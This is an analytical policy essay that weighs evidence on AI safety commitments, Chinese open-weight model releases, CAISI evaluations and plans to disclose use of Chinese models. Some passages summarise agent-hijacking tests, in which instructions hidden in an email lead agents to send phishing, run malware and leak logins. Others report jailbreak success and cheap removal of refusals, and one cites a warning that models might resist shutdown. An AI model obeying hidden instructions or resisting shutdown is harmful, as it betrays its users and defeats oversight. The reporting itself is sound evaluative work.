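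### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They searched for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

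The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All of them reported on what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. The companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on marking AI-made images and sound, but half of them got those points automatically because they made no models that generate images or sound.

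The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three criteria. The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but with eleven companies at zero and none of the other five meeting more than two criteria, the average could not exceed 21 percent.

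A low score is weak evidence that a company's weights are easy to steal, because companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret and the researchers counted only what was public. The score is also less relevant to open-weight developers, since the promise covered only unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments did not suit every signatory. They recommend more precise promises, adapted to what each company does, and a public report six months later on how the company has kept them.

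The scores also show why compliance is poor evidence that the commitments had an effect. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They did not score companies' practices from before 2023 or any company that had not signed, so the audit can't show what the commitments changed.

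### What open-weight developers publish

The Seoul promise is a better test because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published safety frameworks within days of the summit. They are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight by chance, so the deadline probably affected at least when they published.

An effect on releases is harder to find. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's new framework does not promise to disclose assessments, and that the company published none with its Llama 4 models two months later. They also found that Mistral, another signatory, offered only a system for filtering users' requests and did no testing for dangerous abilities. Signing made no visible difference among three Chinese developers. Z.ai had signed and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, but apparently none of them had a public framework in November 2025.

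Published safety tests are also rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years and found published test results for 3.6 percent, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). The Russian site SecurityLab, in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), reports that only nine of the 857 had a public risk assessment before launch. Both figures could be correct, because developers can publish tests after a release, but both sites report them second-hand.

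A count like this gives a tiny variant of a model the same weight as a flagship, though a developer has little reason to test whether a very small model could help with biological weapons. The count would also be more informative alongside a similar one for American and European open models. Chinese industry insiders object that their companies reduce risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). The Chinese companies may well run tests that they don't publish, but a company that downloads the weights can't tell whether those tests took place.

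### The Chinese models of autumn 2026

The most striking change in what developers release came in October and November 2026. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all cut their newest models' ability to attack computer systems after the Chinese government's draft ban on exporting such technology. Alibaba had also withheld its flagship model's weights.

| 2026 | What the developer did | Timing against the draft of 16 October | Other possible causes |
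|---|---|---|---|
| By April | Alibaba kept its best model closed | Before | Income from its paid service |
| August | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | Before | Criticism of GLM-5.2, private talks with officials |
| August | Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max | Before | Competition from other open models |
| 24 October | Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with less cyber training | 8 days after | Poor test results for Kimi K3 |
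| 4 November | Tencent released Hy4 with less cyber training | 19 days after | A series of AI-driven attacks |
| 16 November | Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with less cyber training and closed weights | 31 days after | Income, security incidents |

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text and practice tasks it used to train K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the score is the share of tasks solved, the filtered model failed twice as often. But it did better than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, so the release increased the hacking ability available to people without supervision. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

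Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so Moonshot could still make each open model better at hacking than the one before, as long as each one stayed behind the best closed model.

Tencent removed from its training data material on writing attack code, taking apart compiled software and testing systems by breaking into them, but kept "defensive" content, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Alibaba similarly kept data on finding and fixing flaws but dropped data meant to improve attack skills (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

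Filtering should last longer than trained refusals because removing refusals restores abilities that are still in the weights, while a skill the model never learned has to be taught. Still, anyone with enough attack code and computing power can teach it. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a model with good defensive training will still be of some use to attackers. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but that no method can remove the risk completely.

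### Alibaba's closed flagship

The closed weights of Qwen4-Max are weaker evidence of government influence than the changes in its training. Stan contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, but the contrast applies mainly to the one just before it. Alibaba had already sold its largest models only as a service in 2025. In the spring of 2026 it kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed, published smaller models, and began charging for its coding tool, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

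In Transpacifica, Graham Webster read Alibaba's decision in the spring as company strategy rather than a sign of government pressure, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all went on publishing their best models afterwards. Alibaba departed from its usual practice when it released downloadable weights for Qwen3.8-Max, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a strategic shift, but it returned to that practice with Qwen4-Max.

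Alibaba also had a commercial reason to close the model. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and other hosts could undercut those prices if they had the weights. It plans to publish smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, much as it did in the spring.

The draft might still have influenced Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than the proposed limit, so Alibaba would need a licence to publish the weights but not to sell access from China. However, Moonshot published a larger model while the draft was pending, so the draft did not force large developers to close their weights.

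### Advice or an expected law

The draft catalogue proposes binding rules rather than offering advice, so a company that expects to need a licence has reason to prepare. Ding and Anderson do not quote anyone from the three developers who attributes the changes to the draft. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, cited safety, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will reach a level where people can do real harm with them.

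The legal explanation fits what the developers changed well. The promised automatic licences would not cover AI that officials put in the banned group for malicious code, so a developer that wants to keep publishing weights benefits from keeping its models out of that group. Moonshot and Tencent did this by removing attack skills before publishing.

This explanation fits the dates less well, because Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data, trained K3.1 Pro and trained a comparison version in the eight days after the draft came out. It must have started earlier, perhaps because it expected rules of this kind. If the government influenced models already in training by October, it most likely did so through the private meetings that MOFCOM had been holding with developers since at least July, but outsiders know little about what officials said in them.

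Outside criticism may have contributed too. In July the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, as Webster notes, and Moonshot cut cyber training from its next model. If the test results prompted that decision, official findings changed a release without having legal force. But Moonshot changed its training data, not the safeguards the institutes had criticised.

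Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft. It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights, but it did not reduce the model's ability to carry out attacks. The company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and by Z.ai's own figures the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known ones, according to Axios.

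The review also followed criticism of Z.ai's previous model. According to The Next Web, the non-profit SaferAI had reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was set. The American government was considering restrictions on open models at the time, and Z.ai had taken part in the MOFCOM meetings. These circumstances gave Z.ai reason to see value in a two-week delay even without a published guideline.

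American developers are a rough comparison group, because China's draft did not address them. Anthropic had limited its most cyber-capable model to selected organisations since the spring, and OpenAI let officials approve the customers for GPT-5.6. Their actions suggest that alarm about models' hacking skills was enough to make some companies restrict access without any Chinese rule, though pressure from Washington also contributed. Open-weight developers outside China, such as Amazon and Mistral, would be a closer comparison, but there does not seem to be a public count of how many have removed attack data.

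DeepSeek has since gone further in its stated policy. In a report on its website, it warned that it might not publish the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. Actualno links the policy to a change in attitudes in China, including a September framework in which the country's cybersecurity standards committee warned that the strongest models might evade safeguards and resist being shut down. If that link is right, this is a rare case of official guidance shaping a policy on open weights.

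DeepSeek lists four kinds of danger that closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice: cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, which is voluntary, but the Commission can now fine developers of systemic-risk models that fail to meet the legal duties behind it. The company may have borrowed the Code's categories to prepare for those duties. It also decides for itself whether a model is safe enough, and the wording leaves it free to publish one that isn't.

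MOFCOM's final catalogue could help separate these explanations. If the ministry drops the entries on malicious code, or automatically approves every open release regardless of the model's capabilities, a developer that left out attack data only to prepare for the rules would have a commercial reason to restore it in its next model, while one that feared what its model might do would still leave it out.

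## Whether warnings and disclosure change what users choose

Governments can also try to influence which models companies choose. Since September 2025 the United States has published test results on Chinese open models, and in November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose which of these models they use. American use of Chinese models grew quickly between those dates, but it might have grown faster without the warnings, so the growth does not show that they failed.

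### What CAISI has tested

The 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI had released five reports by August 2026, according to CNAS. It released a sixth, on GLM-5.3, in September.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, censorship | Behind American models in capability, cost and security |
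| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind; cheaper than a similar American model on most tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Probably the best open model when it came out |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | Cyber skills | Better than GLM-5.2, well behind the best closed models |
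| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills, at least | The most cyber-capable open model so far |

The first report had the most alarming results for a company choosing a model. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

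Ten months later, GLM-5.2 did much better. It withstood every public hijacking attack in the test, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as closed American models. A company that avoided every Chinese model because of the R1 result would have been relying on outdated evidence.

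CAISI mostly publishes results and leaves readers to decide how to act on them. The closest thing to advice came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said when announcing the DeepSeek results that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This went well beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested one company's models and "foreign AI" also includes models from companies such as France's Mistral.

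### Disputes over the evaluations

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is harder to dismiss than a developer's selection of its best scores because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on.

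To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It estimates each model's skill and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. A 400-point lead on the skill scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

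That average can mislead individual users because CAISI gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three maths tests but solved an estimated 32 percent of the cyber tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Neither result is much help to a company that wants summaries of customer calls.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI shows a widening gap between the US and China, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one, and says CAISI probably has a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement alone does not show bias. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the first report to declare that "American AI dominates", and readers who distrust the department may discount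 its warnings.

CAISI's conclusion about cost also changed quickly. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar skill and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, partly because of how the two companies charge. Its price for new input was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its price for input it had already processed was a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's, which benefits agents that reread the same documents many times.

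In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that their developers add to the public service, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers. It notes that Z.ai's paid service might behave differently. Running the weights this way is realistic for a company that hosts the model itself, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do with open weights. The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 said it costs $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

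CAISI has also stopped publishing some of its findings. In a letter to Lutnick in August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained that recent evaluations no longer covered censorship, although the Action Plan had asked for it to be covered. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do leave it out. The earlier results were useful because they showed differences between languages. Kimi K2 Thinking followed about 26 percent of the Chinese government's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. Khanna also cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. One head of CAISI had lost the job after four days, and the next resigned after three months.

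### What the usage figures count

The most quoted usage figures come from the gateway OpenRouter. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June, according to Dawn. Uren (2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of American use of the service in August, measured in tokens. In October the three most used models were all Chinese, according to the Hindustan Times.

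The three American companies' share of traffic fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, but use of their models may still have grown. If total traffic doubled over that period, their traffic rose by a fifth, from 55 units to 66. The two figures also don't show why the share fell. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline frightened some customers, but cheaper and better open models also came out in the spring.

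OpenRouter's customers are also atypical. They use the service to switch between models, while a bank with a ChatGPT contract has no reason to use it. This makes open models look more popular in OpenRouter's data than they are across the whole market. But the data leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, so they miss much of the use that open weights make possible.

Open models' share of spending can also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If closed models cost 30 times as much per token, the largest difference the House committees found, the open models' 60 percent of tokens would account for only about 5 percent of spending. Companies that host the weights themselves may pay the developer nothing, so revenue figures understate the use of open models even more.

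Download counts include self-hosting users, but they don't measure use after the download. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year before the House committees reported, according to Bot Mutiny. One download might serve millions of customers or never be used, and an automated system may fetch the same model every time it restarts. A count for the original model also misses downloads of altered versions, which appear under their own names. By March 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

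Downloads also vary widely for reasons unrelated to official warnings. A month after its release, before CAISI had published anything about it, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### How to measure a warning's effect

Researchers could test a warning in the same way as a voluntary commitment, by comparing what it covered with something similar that it did not. For example, if a government warned users about one open model but not a similar one, researchers could compare how use of the two models changed.

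| Monthly downloads | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned model | 100 | 90 | -10 |
| Similar model | 100 | 120 | +20 |

The warned model lost 10 downloads while the similar one gained 20, which makes the estimated effect -30. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is right only if the two models would have grown equally without the warning and the warning had no effect on the similar model. If both would have reached 110, but the warning drives away 20 of the warned model's users and 10 of them switch to the similar one, the result is again 90 and 120. The true effect on the warned model is -20, but the calculation gives -30 because it counts the 10 switchers twice.

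A warning on one model can also put people off similar models. If two models would each have reached 130 downloads without the warning, and it reduced downloads by 40 for the model that carried it and by 10 for the other, the totals would again be 90 and 120. The difference between them would be 30, but the true effect on the model with the warning would be -40.

Researchers can test the first condition by checking whether the two models' downloads moved together in the months before the warning. They can also repeat the calculation for a month without a warning. If the result is again -30, the method is picking up ordinary fluctuations. Downloads vary too much for one pair of models to be enough, so a convincing study would need several warnings and several comparisons for each.

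The effect of a real warning is hard to measure, as the September 2025 case shows. DeepSeek released a new model, V3.2-Exp, and cut its prices by more than half on 29 September, the day before the CAISI report came out. Any change in use that October could be due to either event. Qwen is the obvious comparison, but Lutnick had warned against foreign AI in general, which may have affected Qwen too. An American model such as gpt-oss is also a flawed comparison, because it might have gained the users that DeepSeek lost.

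It is harder to tell whether CAISI's later reports affected downloads, because CAISI tests prominent models soon after they come out, when downloads change fastest. For example, it published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release.

CAISI has published download figures but no estimate of how its warning affected downloads. It reported that DeepSeek downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but that figure covers the months before the warning and includes downloads driven by excitement over R1's launch. The public argument about whether Americans are ignoring the warnings relies on trends like this, without comparing them to trends for another model.

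### Evidence from other warnings and bans

The most relevant study of a ban on AI concerns a closed service, ChatGPT. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, which gave determined users a way to reach ChatGPT. Someone who had already downloaded an open model would not need such a tool to keep using it.

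Evidence about security warnings is less direct, because it concerns ordinary software. In 2014, weeks after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, choosing at random which to contact first. Just over a week later, about 40 percent of the contacted operators had fixed the flaw, compared with about 27 percent of the others. Because the choice was random, this is much stronger evidence than any comparison of two models' downloads.

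Evidence from warnings to software operators suggests that a warning can work even after heavy news coverage if it reaches the right person and names a specific problem. But those operators could install a free fix and keep the same software. A company that reads about DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking has to replace the model or build defences around it, so a general press release would probably have a smaller effect.

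In an indirect example, official suspicion seems to have turned private buyers away from Kaspersky's antivirus software years before the 2024 sales ban. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products, and the retailer Best Buy stopped selling them. Kaspersky reported that its North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018, although its worldwide revenue rose slightly. Private buyers could still legally use the software at that time, but they could also buy American antivirus programs at similar prices, and Best Buy's decision made Kaspersky harder to buy. Neither condition clearly holds for open-weight models, which people can download free from several sites.

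### What three companies told Congress

The best account of how American companies choose Chinese models comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). Over seven months, the committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and all three companies briefed committee staff. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They wrote to companies whose use of Chinese models was already public, so the cases show why and how these companies use the models but not how common such use is.

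Airbnb uses one customised version of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told congressional committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". It also says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, which these volumes don't rule out because it has not published its total use.

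DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. Anysphere's customers learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Flexibility may have mattered more to the three companies than the price per token. The price difference of up to 30 times compares Chinese models with the most expensive American ones, and CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar skill. OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-5.4 mini, so DoorDash could not run it on its own servers or retrain it as freely as an open model. The committees did not estimate the cost of self-hosting, so they could not determine whether cost or flexibility mattered more.

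Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always ignore security to get lower upfront costs. But DoorDash does take security precautions. According to Uren, the company treats whatever a model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. It allows only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also uses several overlapping safeguards.

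These precautions address the right problem, since hijacking works by getting an agent to act on an attacker's text. The hash check shows only that the file is the one the developer published, not that the developer trained it honestly. No public evidence links DoorDash's measures to CAISI's reports, but the measures do show that a warning could succeed without reducing use, by persuading companies to handle a model more carefully. Download counts would not show this effect.

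Some of the committees' other arguments give a company little reason to switch models. The committees found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and noted that American companies use some of the same model families. But anyone can use published weights, and the army's choice of model doesn't give it access to Airbnb's data.

Anysphere is the only company that has talked of dropping Chinese open models. It told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" the models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The inquiry may have prompted this, and the order against DeepSeek in federal agencies may have made the risk look more real. However, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, and Cursor has helped to train Grok. SpaceX therefore has a reason to drop Kimi in favor of its own models, whatever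 Congress thinks.

A warning is probably much more likely to change a company's choice if it arrives before the company builds on the model. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but replacing one that it had built into a larger system would take up to six months. CNAS (2026) proposed in June that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. CAISI's assessments have been taking about three weeks, and 72 hours may allow time for only a few automated tests.

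Warnings about developers may affect users' choices less than warnings about models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The accusation might make a customer worry about future sanctions, but the copying would not make Alibaba's Qwen less safe to run. In October, Chinese models held the top three places on OpenRouter.

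### The disclosure plan

In November 2026 three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Companies such as Airbnb would have to post the information on their websites, according to the report carried by the Hindustan Times. The aim is to "name and shame" companies into using the models less, without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

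A company can disclose only what it knows, and a firm whose programmers use Cursor had no easy way to find out that Composer 2 was based on Kimi. Details of a model's origin can get lost in software as easily as its licence terms do. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Without one, the plan would mainly cover companies that download Chinese weights themselves, and others could keep using the same models through a supplier. Officials would also need to define when a retrained model no longer counts as Chinese, which would be as difficult as it would be for a ban.

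Somebody would have to check the disclosures, because a company has a reason to say nothing if it expects bad publicity for an honest answer and no penalty for a false one. An outsider identified the model behind Composer 2 because Cursor sells it to the public, but nobody outside Airbnb could easily identify a model that summarises its support calls.

The plan also assumes that someone who matters to the company will object. Few Airbnb guests are likely to cancel a booking because of the model behind the help desk. The company's history suggests that politicians pay more attention. In October 2025, weeks after Lutnick's warning, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said openly that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The chairmen of the two House committees cited that remark when they opened their inquiry the following April, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation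 into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb now stresses how few Chinese models it uses, but it was still using Qwen in November.

Business customers might react more strongly. A defence supplier that learned its software vendor used Qwen might ask for a different model, particularly if it feared that federal contract rules would soon cover all Chinese developers. The threat of a later ban would be the main reason for such customers to switch.

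Companies also need something to switch to. The committees found that the best American open model placed only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If switching means paying more for a less adaptable model, many companies will accept some embarrassment. That embarrassment may also fade as more companies disclose that they use Chinese models. If only five large companies do, newspapers will name them, but a list of two hundred may reassure others that the choice is normal.

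Even if a disclosure rule shamed no company, it could produce the figures on self-hosted use that OpenRouter and the download sites cannot supply. Officials could also test the rule's effect by requiring public disclosure only from companies above a certain revenue and collecting confidential reports from those just below it. Comparing how the two groups' use of Chinese models changed would give the same kind of estimate as the invented example, with less risk that one group's users had moved to the other. Companies below the line might still cut their use because they expected the rule to cover them later, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
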